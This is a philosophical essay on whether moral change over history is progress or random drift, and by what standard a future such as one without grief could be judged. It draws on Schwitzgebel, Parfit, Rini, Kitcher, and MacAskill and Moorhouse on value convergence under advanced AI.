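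Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes a culture by 26 traits, each scored from −1 to 1. One society might value racial equality at 0.8 and another at −0.3. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these values shift at random, and people endorse whichever values they end up with.

Suppose that each trait takes an independent random step every century, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. To measure how far a society is from ours, we can square the difference on each trait and add up the squares. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the expected total for a society n centuries away is

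26 × 0.1² × n = 0.26n

| Society | Expected squared distance from today's values |
|---|---|
| Five centuries ago | 1.30 |
| One century ago | 0.26 |
| Today | 0 |
| One century from now | 0.26 |
| Five centuries from now | 1.30 |

Judged by today's values, history improves until the present and then gets worse at the same rate, only because the present supplies the standard. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines someone who charts how much each past age differed from the present, sees the difference shrinking, and extrapolates. That person would have to predict a future that differs from the present less than the present differs from itself, which is impossible.

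The illusion is more reliable when people have many values. With a single trait, a society five centuries ago is further from us than one four centuries ago only about 58 per cent of the time. With 26 traits, it is further about 89 per cent of the time, because the random steps on different traits partly average out. Societies therefore seem to move fairly steadily towards our values over time, although no single trait does.

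Many people have thought that morals were getting worse, from the Greeks who told of a lost golden age to grandparents who complain about the young. The random walk can explain some of this too. If a woman of 70 still holds the values that were typical when she was 20, the expected squared distance between her values and society's is now 0.13. She sees the random steps society has taken since then as decline, while her grandchildren see them as progress.

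People can also imagine being morally surpassed. Yudkowsky is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and finds it easy to imagine a later civilisation that condemns ours for how we treated them. This shows that we needn't think of ourselves as the moral peak, but not that past changes in values were improvements.

The calculation matters whether or not history is a random walk, because it shows that we should expect the past to look steadily worse than the present even without any progress.

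### Testing for trends and attraction

Schwitzgebel first proposed looking for long trends. Historians would choose about twelve moral issues discussed since ancient times and score philosophers' opinions on each, period by period. In his simulated random walk, each opinion moves by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 per period. In his simulation of progress, each opinion also moves a steady 0.1 per period towards some target.

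One could look for the push by counting reversals, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests, but this works poorly over short periods. In a random walk, two successive steps go in opposite directions half the time, and Schwitzgebel's push lowers that only to 44 per cent. The total movement is more informative. Over twenty periods the push adds up to 2, while the random steps typically produce a net movement of about 0.8.

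Finding the most extreme opinions at the beginning and end of the record is weaker evidence of progress than Schwitzgebel supposed. He expected progress to put them there, and a random walk to put them in the middle just as often. But long random walks also tend to have their extremes near the ends. They reach their highest point in the first or last tenth of the period about 41 per cent of the time, twice as often as if every date were equally likely.

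His 2025 version compares societies that start with different values. If history has an arc, some values should be "magnetic". Societies near such a value should stay there or soon return, and societies far from it should gradually approach it, with some setbacks. If history is a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and different societies should move in different directions.

Suppose that 0.8 is a magnetic value for some trait, and that each century a society closes a fifth of its distance from it, apart from the random step. Then

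average change = 0.2 × (0.8 − present position)

Under attraction, a society at −0.6 moves up by 0.28 on average, one at 0.7 moves up by 0.02, and one at 0.9 moves down by 0.02. In a random walk, the average change is zero wherever a society starts. If researchers plotted each society's change against its starting position, attraction would produce a line that slopes downwards and crosses zero at the magnetic value, while a random walk would produce a flat line.

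Attraction also brings societies together. The table follows two societies that start at −0.6 and 0.7. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap.

| Centuries later | Average position of the first, with attraction | Average position of the second, with attraction | Typical gap, with attraction | Typical gap, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
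| 5 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.37 |

A random walk can look like attraction for two reasons. First, the scale stops at 1, so a society already there can only stay or move down. Second, measurement error can create an apparent change. If researchers overestimate how much a society valued honour in 1400, their next estimate will probably be lower even if nothing changed. A third measurement helps with this second problem, as it does when people answer a survey three times.

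### Momentum and contact between cultures

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that moral change might be a random walk with momentum. No direction is favoured at the start, but a society that has begun to move one way is likely to continue, and the longer it does, the more likely it is to keep going. Moral fashions of the kind Hanson describes could behave like this. Several centuries of momentum would look exactly like a moral arc to people inside such a society.

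Schwitzgebel replies that this is a reason to compare cultures, since momentum should carry different cultures in different directions. If ten independent societies each picked one of two directions at random, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. But if five of them copied one capital and five copied another, the chance would be 1 in 2.

Real societies have copied and coerced one another a great deal, as they did over slavery, and independence movements borrowed one another's arguments and tactics. Eurasia and the Americas before 1492 would make a better comparison, but few written records survive from the Americas.

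The choice of period matters as well. Schwitzgebel guesses that changes in opinion since the 1600s would look like progress, and that changes since antiquity would look more like a random walk. Someone who thinks moral progress depends on the wide exchange of ideas could defend using the shorter period, because it begins after the spread of printing. But industrialisation also happened in that period, and it could have pushed values in one direction whether or not there were good arguments for the change.

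### Benefits that people already recognised

Some writers on rationality think that progress and drift may both be real, but in different values. They say that the clearest cases of progress give more people benefits that nearly everyone already recognised. Almost anyone in history would have agreed that a slave would be better off free if nobody else lost anything by it. People defended slavery mainly by claiming that some people were better off as slaves, which was usually false, or that the benefit to others justified slavery.

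Other changes seem to have no such direction. Our ancestors might be horrified that we rarely see our second cousins, and that we leave courts and officials to defend our honour. Different ages have also balanced pride with humility, or honesty with tact, in different ways, and there is little reason to think the balance keeps getting better. On the mixed view, we can hope for more progress of the first kind while values of the second kind move away from ours.

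Values would still change a lot. If six of Schwitzgebel's 26 traits stayed fixed and the other 20 drifted, the expected squared distance from today's values after five centuries would be 1.0 instead of 1.3.

This way of sorting changes partly avoids the circularity, because it relies on a judgement that people in the past shared. But it leaves out the hard question by assuming that nobody is made worse off. A slaveholder could correctly say both that the slave would be better off free and that he himself would be better off with a slave if that harmed nobody. Abolition helped the slave and made the slaveholder worse off, so to call it progress we have to give the slave's gain at least as much weight as the slaveholder's loss. Many slaveholders did not accept that weighting, so we can't base it on a judgement they shared.

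The criterion also has trouble with extended families. People in any century would agree that a lonely widower would be better off if his cousins visited every fortnight. By the same criterion, the weakening of family ties took away a recognised benefit and was not mere movement. One could reply that the cousins gained the freedom to do something else, but then we have to weigh one benefit against another again, probably using today's weights.

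The criterion does avoid circularity when some people gain and nobody loses anything they valued. Parents in 1500 wanted their children to live, so by their own values they would call today's much lower child mortality an improvement. But this is the optimists' original case, in which people get better means to unchanged ends. It covers few of the famous moral changes, because most of them required somebody to give up power.

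### The records a test would need

A good test would follow many societies, with as little contact between them as possible, over several centuries. The World Values Survey covers only about forty years, so researchers would have to score laws, sermons, philosophy and private letters from earlier periods. Ideally, the scorers would not know which period a text comes from, but its language will often reveal this. Schwitzgebel accepts that the result may depend on scoring decisions that are hard to justify.

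The researchers should also choose their issues before looking at how opinions changed. If the 26 traits followed random walks, about half would rise over any period, and a writer who described only those would have about thirteen examples of growing moral concern. Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* argues that the familiar story of an expanding moral circle leaves out what modern people have stopped caring about, such as gods, sacred places, graves and fetuses. Attitudes to abortion and infanticide have gone from acceptance to prohibition and back in many places, which looks more like a cycle or a random walk than a steady trend.

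The optimist can answer that people stopped honouring gods because they stopped believing in them, just as they stopped believing in witches. This doesn't explain why people care less about graves, since everyone has always known that the dead are dead. Beliefs about an afterlife may explain part of that change. A fair test must include such cases and record the beliefs that went with them.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to help AI systems learn how moral views change, so that the systems do not entrench today's mistakes. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models, programs that learn to produce text, for each of nine centuries. They also wrote 5,104 questions for scoring models on 19 aspects of morality.

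This collection is not yet enough to test for an arc. Nearly all the texts are in English, so they cover roughly one culture. Nine centuries provide only eight changes from one century to the next, and in a series that short even a pure random walk usually seems to return towards its average. The researchers also started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so their medieval models may have kept some modern values. The researchers report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

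Their measure of progress also can't distinguish it from drift. In their forecasting test, a system scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries, and the furthest centuries count most. The researchers deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better, so a system that predicted a random walk would score as well as one that predicted moral discovery. The best forecasting score, 31.7, went to a method that only matched the latest century, which is also the best way to forecast a random walk. But methods that extrapolated past changes reached 31.3, and with a different training technique extrapolation did better. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the scores are too close to support either progress or drift.

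### Why societies might be drawn to a value

Even if researchers found a magnetic value, it might not be a good one. When sugar becomes cheap, people in very different countries eat more of it, but this doesn't show that sugar is good for them. Schwitzgebel says that a long trend is necessary for progress but not sufficient, and that steady decline could produce the same pattern.

He credits François Kammerer with an alternative he calls Capitalist Dominance, in which history has an arc but not a moral one. A reader of his post raised another possibility, that large groups of cooperating people defeat smaller ones. Loyalty would then spread from clan to tribe to nation because it helps groups win. Many people would approve of this wider loyalty, but selection would have produced it whether or not it was right.

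Huemer thinks moral truth best explains the long trend towards liberal values, by which he means equality, respect for individuals and opposition to needless violence. He points to the end of legal slavery, the abolition of torture in most countries and the spread of votes for women. He also cites a fall in Europe's yearly murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today, although better policing could reduce murder without changing anyone's values. These changes fit together as parts of one outlook, and Huemer doubts that many unrelated causes would all have pushed in the same direction.

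Hanson replies in *Testing Moral Progress* that a single cause, wealth, explains most of them. Like the modernisation theorists, he links these values to national wealth, adding that unusual jumps in wealth go with unusual jumps in values. Within a country, richer people do not hold more of these values than poorer people, so the whole society's wealth seems to be what matters. Wealth can't be the full explanation, since Canada and Hong Kong moved apart on homosexuality while their incomes stayed similar. But it is a serious alternative to moral truth as an explanation for any attraction researchers might find.

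Hanson also argues that rational learning should not produce a steady trend. If a man is 20 per cent sure that slavery is wrong, but expects to be 60 per cent sure in ten years, he should be 60 per cent sure already. Skyrms placed this condition on trustworthy changes of belief. *The Narrowing Circle* raises the same puzzle about people who predict moral progress, since they could adopt the better view now.

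This argument is weaker than Hanson's evidence about wealth. If slavery is in fact wrong, honest inquirers who start out 20 per cent confident that it is wrong will on average become more confident as they learn, so historians may well see a trend in hindsight. A trend that people could predict in advance is harder to reconcile with learning, but it could still happen if slaveholders had an interest in resisting the arguments, or if change had to wait for a new generation.

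An attractor would still be some evidence of moral truth. Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent probability to a random walk, 20 per cent to attraction towards moral truth and 30 per cent to attraction by something else, such as wealth. Clear evidence of an attractor would rule out the random walk and double the probability of attraction towards moral truth to 40 per cent, but attraction by something else would remain more likely, at 60 per cent.

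Researchers could try to test whether wealth or learning changes people's values. If wealth is the cause, values should change after a country discovers oil and change back when it becomes poor. If people are learning, new values should spread along with the arguments for them, including to countries that are no richer than before, and should mostly survive a depression. But people can also accept bad arguments, and we need to know what makes a moral standard correct to tell which arguments were good.

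## Whose values should be the standard

Anyone who wants to judge whether later generations accepted good or bad arguments needs a standard. There are at least five candidates: the values people hold now, the values they would hold after ideal reflection, moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, success in solving moral problems, and the values of future people.

Suppose a company develops a treatment that stops grief. People who take it remember the dead fondly and look after the living, but a death no longer hurts them. The first to take it are widows and widowers who are too unhappy to care for their children. Later, parents give it to their babies, partly because employers prefer workers who never need time off to mourn. By 2200 nobody grieves, and people are content and think of grief as a disease of the past.

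The first widows may not have changed their values, since they had always wanted to look after their children. But people in 2200 see no value in grief, whereas many of their ancestors thought it a fitting part of love. People didn't abandon the older view because of an argument, so their values have drifted whichever standard we choose, though whether the drift was also progress depends on the standard.

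| Standard | Verdict on the end of grief |
|---|---|
| Present values held fixed | A loss, if people now value grief as part of love more than they dislike its pain |
| Idealised values | Progress, if people who fully understood both lives would choose the painless one; neither progress nor loss, if reflection gives no single answer |
| Independent moral facts | Progress, if only the suffering matters; a loss, if we owe grief to people we love |
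| Solving problems | Progress for the widows, uncertain for the babies |
| Values of those alive in 2200 | Progress |

### Present values held fixed

*Value Deathism*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues for judging the future by the values people hold now. If later people have different values, they will not make the world as good, by our values, as it could have been. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects human values to keep changing, and Hanson thinks it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours. The post compares such views to deciding that death is good because it is unavoidable, and argues that an unavoidable change can still be a loss. Gradual change is no better, since the world at the end is the same.

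A commenter on the post argues that we have reason to care about a world we won't live to see, because nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that someone tortured their family a minute after they died. Similarly, a woman who wants her grandchildren to mourn her won't feel better if she is told that they will be happy not to mourn her.

The main difficulty is deciding which present values should count. Another commenter distinguishes the values of modern, educated Westerners from the core values that all civilisations have shared. People in 1700 could have used the same argument to make their own values permanent, and few modern Westerners wish they had succeeded. The shared core has survived every change so far, but it may be too vague to settle a question about grief.

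Growing up raises a similar problem. If a nine-year-old boy could fix his values for life, he might rule out romance, a choice most adults would regret. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* raises the problem more generally, objecting that a common argument that AI systems will end up with worthless aims applies just as well to any descendants who change.

Present values may also include a willingness to defer to people in the future. One reader of *Value Deathism* wants people who have seen what the future is like, and have thought about it, to make the decisions there, even if he isn't one of them. If most of us agree with him, judging by present values partly means judging by later ones. But the people of 2200 may not meet his condition, because although they have seen their own world, they have never felt the grief they call a disease.

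### Idealised values

People can be wrong about what to value by their own standards. A man who loves his puppy and worries about its happiness would stop worrying if he learned that it was a robot without feelings. Some philosophers therefore appeal to what people would value under better conditions. Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of her situation and reasoned without error. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and expected fully rational people to agree about what anyone in given circumstances should do.

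Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity in 2004. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

These views are attractive because they allow for mistakes about value without requiring values that exist apart from people. They also avoid leaving the judgement about grief to people who know only life with it or only life without it. A woman who understood both lives might conclude that she had valued attachment all along and that the pain was only a sign of it, and so take the treatment. Or she might conclude that the pain was part of caring, and decline the treatment.

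*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that people cannot defer forever to an idealized version of themselves, and have to create themselves instead. A being with full information would be utterly different from a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light on tiny mirrors. The patterns are probably not conscious, and the imagined Carlsmith cannot explain their appeal, but he says it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. The ordinary Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

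The same problem arises with ordinary reading. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns altruistic readers into egoists. If ideal reflection includes reading it, an altruist's idealised values may be selfish. If we leave it out because we dislike the result, we use our present values to choose the method that is supposed to correct them.

We could let each person choose how to reflect, but people are as divided about methods as about values, and some would choose badly. Someone might decide to stop thinking as soon as they felt certain. To say that they would choose a better method if they were wiser, we need an account of wisdom that doesn't depend on the method. Their approval of a method after using it isn't enough to justify it, because a victim of brainwashing may also approve of having been brainwashed.

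The order in which someone considers things can also matter. Suppose a woman gives full weight to anything that agrees with her current leaning and half weight to anything that goes against it. She starts out neutral and reads two books. A memoir about the misery of grief is worth 4 points in favour of the treatment, and a novel about love is worth 5 points against.

| Order | After the first book | After the second book | Her conclusion |
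|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then novel | +4 | 4 − 2.5 = +1.5 | Take the treatment |
| Novel, then memoir | −5 | −5 + 2 = −3 | Keep grief |

She reads the same books in either order but reaches opposite conclusions. A defender of idealised values can say that half weighting is a bias, and that with full weights she would end at −1 in both cases. But without an independent truth about final values, nothing could show that one weighting is more accurate than the other, and most defenders of idealised values hope not to rely on such a truth.

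Full weights would not make different people agree, either. Someone who gave the memoir 6 points instead of 4 would end at +1 and take the treatment. The Chinese and American students who weighed an innocent man's liberty against public peace may have differed in this way. We can expect them to converge only if we have reason to think that reflection would bring their weights together as well as their beliefs.

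We may not need complete convergence, however. If almost every reasonable way of reflecting led people to reject a future full of torture, we could rely on that agreement even if they still disagreed about grief. We could then use idealised values to judge the worst and best futures, but not many of those in between. This is probably too modest a result for Smith, but it would be useful to anyone who mainly wants to avoid disasters.

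### Moral facts and evolutionary debunking

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, even after ideal reflection. If they are right, everyone in 2200 could be wrong about grief, and so could everyone today. The aim of reflection would then be to find the moral truth, and the best order in which to read the books would be whichever leads to it.

Some realists argue that we need mind-independent moral facts to explain why societies converge on the same values. Sauer believes in moral progress but not in such facts. He rejects the argument because he thinks people agreed on basic values from the start, which leaves no convergence to explain. His reply removes one reason to believe in mind-independent moral facts, but doesn't show that there are none.

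Realists' main difficulty is explaining how anyone could know these facts. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species does grow there, but you no longer have good grounds for it.

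According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have reason to doubt our moral beliefs because natural selection would have shaped them whether or not they were true. Joyce argues that our capacity for moral thought evolved because it helped people cooperate, and that we can explain it without assuming that moral facts exist. Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an unlikely coincidence if the values they passed on matched those truths.

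Ancestors who hated being apart from their children probably looked after them better, so we might have inherited grief and the feeling that it is fitting, whether or not it is. But selection also gave us our dislike of pain. If being a product of selection discredits both, we have nothing left to judge the treatment by.

Some philosophers therefore use the argument selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that an evolutionary origin undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone, which selection would not have favoured. Someone who accepts this could say that the argument undermines our belief that grief is fitting but not our belief that suffering is bad, so the treatment was progress. But selection plausibly shaped our view that suffering is bad as well as our view of whose suffering counts, and impartiality alone doesn't determine what we should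 be impartial about.

Street's own solution is to give up independent moral facts. On her view, moral truths depend on what follows from a creature's own values, so there is no external standard that evolved values could fail to meet. Nobody thinks our table manners are mistaken, for example, just because people with a different history would have had different ones. But creatures that had evolved differently would then have different moral truths. The view also brings back the difficulties of idealised values, because learning where a value came from can itself change a person's mind. If one woman stops valuing grief after learning why it evolved and another still values it, neither has made a mistake unless their other values settle the matter.

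The damage debunking does depends on how wrong it shows our values to be. If they are roughly right, we can correct them and still judge the future tolerably well. If they are hopelessly wrong, choosing "whatever the true morality requires" as our standard wouldn't help, because we would need sound values to justify that choice too. Dale and Saad regard debunking arguments this sweeping as arguably the least plausible, since people may have better reason to reject such an argument than to give up so many of their beliefs.

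### Progress without a fixed goal

In *Progressive Valuation*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes progress as overcoming deficiencies in people's judgements about what to pursue and how to live. He rejects the idea that values already exist for people to discover. The new judgements must affect what people do, be justified at the time, and stay justified as people make other justified changes. People work out what counts as justification from past successes and failures, and keep revising it, much as scientists revise their methods. Medicine shows the appeal of this approach, because doctors could tell that curing scurvy was progress without having a picture of perfect health.

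Buchanan and Powell also refuse to define progress by a fixed list of moral principles. People have often been wrong about morality, and we have no reason to think we have removed the causes of their errors. The risk of error remains even if there are independent moral facts, since nobody can claim to know them all, or if morality is whatever people would agree on in ideal conditions, since nobody reasons in such conditions.

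Buchanan and Powell give some content to a standard that critics may call empty because it is so open to revision. They say judgements about progress are more reliable when people have good information, know about the alternatives, hear from everyone affected and can argue as equals. They also suggest that as people find more ways to improve society without serious moral drawbacks, they may no longer count changes with such drawbacks as progress. By that stricter standard, forcing the treatment on people would not be progress even if everyone was better off afterwards.

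The treatment plainly solved a problem for the widows. The babies are a harder case, because they had no problem when their parents treated them. A problem can disappear because someone has solved it or because nobody is left who minds. By 2200 nobody can describe from experience what the treatment took away, so people are poorly placed to judge it by Buchanan and Powell's conditions. They would be better placed if some families still grieved and the rest listened to them. Kitcher's requirement that a change stay justified doesn't solve this, because the treatment has also changed the people who would have to justify it.

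### The values of those who will live then

The case for letting future people judge their own world is that they have to live in it. We would object if people in 1700 had found a way to make us share their values. The philosopher Regina Rini asks whether we should use psychology and gene editing to influence what our descendants care about. One reason to do so is that some moral projects, such as ending racism, take several generations, so later people will have to finish them.

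But Rini also gives reasons to hold back. We are not certain enough of our own values to fix them for others, and nobody today could sensibly decide what people should think about the ownership of media that don't exist yet. The technology would probably belong to people who benefit from the current distribution of power, and they might use it to make later generations less willing to question that power. Our descendants might also justly resent an influence they could not escape.

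This standard is hard to apply because our choices help determine who the judges will be and what they value. Suppose we fund the treatment. The people of 2200 will then rate their own world 9 out of 10 and a world with grief 3. If we don't fund it, they will value grief, and will rate their own world 8 and a painless one 4. Each population prefers its own world, so asking future people does not tell us which world to create. They might prefer their own world even if their values were the result of random drift.

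We could compare the 9 with the 8 and choose the treatment, but that would be judging by how satisfied people are, and the easiest way to raise that score may be to make people who are easily satisfied. Hanson's standard of survival would avoid the tie, but only by ignoring how either population lives.

### Parfit's young Russian

A conflict between earlier and later values can also arise within one life. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and to regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to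 revoke the document.

His wife may feel that agreeing would betray the man she married. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, unlike a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he has made a friend promise to withhold, so clouded judgement can't explain her feeling. Normally a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him even if the promise says he can't, just as a general can order a retreat after telling his troops to ignore any later orders. Parfit concludes that she can think she is still bound only if she thinks she made the promise to someone else, the young man who no longer exists. This makes some sense on his view that personal identity consists in connections, such as memory and character, that can weaken over time.

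If she is right, values can keep some authority after the person who held them has given them up, which would help those who want to judge the future by present values. But Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that the argument also works against the young man. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, he inherits the land, and his earlier self had no right to give it away. Parfit himself sees some force in the claim that people can bind only their present selves.

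The wife has aged too, and Beck argues that if she has also become a new self, the promise no longer binds her. She may not be the wife whose consent the document requires, since the man she married has in this sense died. If her husband has instead kept most of his memories and character, he may have kept some right to release her.

It also matters that many readers sympathise with the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that he was a bigot who wanted to leave his estates to a league for driving out Jews, and that he became tolerant in middle age. Few people would want his wife to hold him to the document. This suggests that our intuitions about the original case depend more on which values we think are better than on which came first.

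The argument for favouring the later side is even stronger for civilisations. We can argue about whether the middle-aged Russian is the same person as the young one, but people in 2200 will certainly not be us. We may try to persuade them, or leave them institutions that they can change, but our right to bind them is weaker than the young Russian's right to bind his older self.

### Adaptive preferences

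In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers say that people have adaptive preferences when they come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster, who made the fable famous among philosophers, contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. On one account, the fox thinks less of these grapes but still likes sweet ones, while someone who deliberately changes what she wants also changes her reasons for preferring one kind of thing to another.

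People often adapt their preferences to what is available to them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being. A woman whom the law keeps out of school may say she never wanted to study. Her contentment doesn't show that the law is harmless, because she might have wanted to study if schools had been open to her.

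But adapting can be sensible. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has not deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and distinguishes good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal of them. This test works well for the violinist, who remembers playing and can compare it with conducting, but less well when the appraisal has adapted too. The people of 2200 would approve of their indifference to death, but they would be judging it by values that the treatment helped to form.

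Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that an adaptive preference can be a poor guide either to a person's own interests or to what justice requires. If girls cannot go to school, a girl may be rational to prefer housework to an ambition she cannot fulfil, but her preference gives the state no reason to keep the schools closed to her. The same distinction applies to grief. The parents who treated their babies may have chosen well, given what employers wanted, but it may still have been unjust that employers could demand it.

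### Whether contentment shows that a change was good

Philosophers of disability have argued about how far to trust reports of contentment. Elizabeth Barnes holds that disability makes a life different but not in itself worse, and objects to dismissing what disabled people say as mere adaptation. *How Disability Affects Well-Being* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that disabled people typically live good lives but have lower well-being on average, partly because of prejudice and unfair treatment. So far as these findings rely on people's own reports, they count against the idea that people adapt completely to any circumstances, since complete adaptation would leave no difference in the reports.

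People can also be right to welcome something that was not for the best. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, gives the example of a woman who is glad to have a child she loves, although her life would have gone better without the child. Someone who grew up deaf may also be glad to be who she is, and may not identify with the hearing person she would otherwise have become. In both cases the gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the alternative would have been worse.

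This is a problem for reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it", which Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines. If a couple would be glad to have a child and equally glad to have stayed childless, neither prediction helps them decide. We can likewise learn little from present satisfaction with the sexual revolution, or from contentment in 2200, if people would have been content either way. Contentment in 2200 does rule out some ways the treatment might have failed, such as leaving people numb and miserable.

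People who had lived both ways could tell us more. If the treatment were reversible, some people who had always grieved could take it for several years, while some who had taken it since birth stopped for as long. Both groups could then choose how to go on. If most people in each group kept whatever they had tried last, the trial would mainly show that people adapt to either life. If most went back to what they had grown up with, upbringing would be the more likely explanation. But if most people in both groups chose the treatment, that would be good evidence that the end of grief was progress by idealised values. It would not persuade someone who thinks we owe grief to the dead, because the dead have no say in the trial.

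## Whether the causes of past improvement would last in a transformed future

People can use a standard to judge past changes, but not to predict future ones. Even if the end of legal slavery, votes for women and the fall in child mortality were all real improvements, they are a good guide to the future only if their causes would keep working in a world with much more powerful technology.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up this question in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. People are unlikely to reach one of these by luck. They have a better chance if most people with power find roughly the right moral view and want to act on it, or if only some do but can strike bargains with the rest. These people must want to do whatever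 is best, not just something that happens to be good. A man who simply likes feeding the hungry will carry on even if he learns that he could do more good in another way.

### Agreement on health and wealth

People with very different moral views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is because these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not show that humanity already shares the same values. The agreement may therefore end once people can use technology to pursue their different purposes to the limit.

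Hedonists think a life goes well if it is pleasant, while others think it goes well if the person's preferences are satisfied. A cure for malaria helps on either view, since sick people suffer and cannot do what they want. But the most pleasant life possible might be one of constant bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, while the life that satisfies the most preferences might be full of difficult projects. The scores in this table are invented.

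| Life | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and poor | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy and comfortable | 6 | 6 |
| As pleasant as possible | 100 | 5 |
| As many satisfied preferences as possible | 5 | 100 |

Moving people from illness to comfort triples both groups' scores, so they can work together. After that, each group rates the other's ideal slightly below ordinary comfort. Better tools have exposed an existing disagreement without changing anyone's final values.

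Further reflection could also separate people who agree now. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres each can end up at most twenty metres apart, but if they walk a hundred miles each, they could end up two hundred miles apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

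This argument has less force for people who value several things and don't want to maximise any of them. A woman who wants some pleasure, some achievement and time with her family may be content with a future far short of either extreme, and so may most other people. The argument also has little practical force while problems like malaria remain unsolved. But optimists about technology predict a world rich enough to offer either extreme.

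### Three explanations of past convergence

Over the past few centuries, nearly every country has abolished legal slavery, and most governments that are not democratic now claim to be. But the World Values Survey shows countries moving apart on personal freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations for the convergence so far, and none gives much reason to expect more.

| Explanation | Why liberal values spread | What to expect |
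|---|---|---|
| One contingent wave | Liberal countries became powerful and won the major conflicts | Values follow whoever becomes powerful next |
| Fit with industrial society | Societies with liberal values did better economically | The trend may stall or reverse once machines do the work |
| Pressure to conform | Unusual values made trade harder and war more likely | Values move apart if groups no longer need one another |

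If liberal values spread in a single wave that depended on chance, a different winner in the Second World War or the Cold War might have made modern values much more authoritarian. The explanation based on industrial society, which resembles Morris's theory that values follow sources of energy, has the clearest implications for advanced AI. A government that needs educated and willing workers has a reason to treat them well. If human labour lost all economic value, a repressive country might not fall behind its neighbours.

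Pressure to conform can change what people sincerely believe as well as what they say. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Values that spread this way may outlast the pressure for some time, as the culture of honour in the American South outlasted the herding economy that is thought to have produced it.

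All three causes may have contributed. Optimists can add that people also became better informed and better at reasoning, and that this could continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is possible, but doubt that even a reliable cause of past progress would correct the remaining wrongs.

### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Many past reforms depended on action by the people who had been wronged. Enslaved people rebelled, workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote. They could explain what was wrong and cause trouble for those who ignored them, whereas chickens in factory farms can do neither.

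MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many of the most important moral questions to concern beings that don't or can't speak up for themselves. Engineers may be able to create digital minds that work as servants, never complain and even enjoy the work. Some moral views also count it as a loss when a happy person never comes into existence, but people who don't exist can't object.

People can act on behalf of those who cannot speak for themselves, as California's voters did for hens. But campaigners for such victims depend on public sympathy, because the victims cannot strike. Campaigners for hens can point to lame birds, whereas someone who objected to the digital servants would have no suffering to point to, and a hedonist might say nothing was wrong. The servants' contentment would not prove that the arrangement was acceptable, because their makers chose to make them content.

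### Better advice and greater wealth

The optimist's best reply is that people will have much better help with moral questions. Bostrom has suggested that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just capable of doing philosophy. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might do much better. It could correct false beliefs about a policy's effects and point out where someone's conclusions contradict their principles. If most moral disagreement comes from such errors, correcting them should bring people closer to agreement.

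MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to let people reflect much more, but they say people might still disagree because they start from different intuitions and have different views about how to reflect. For example, people differ over how much weight to give a simple theory that conflicts with a strong intuition. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure may disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet. An adviser could correct every error of fact and logic without settling these disagreements.

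People may also not want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Similarly, a man buying his wife a birthday present who suspects that after a thousand years of reflection he would think the money should go to strangers will probably still buy the present. The adviser could explain its reasons, but he might not understand them, just as a Sumerian priest would not understand an argument for online privacy.

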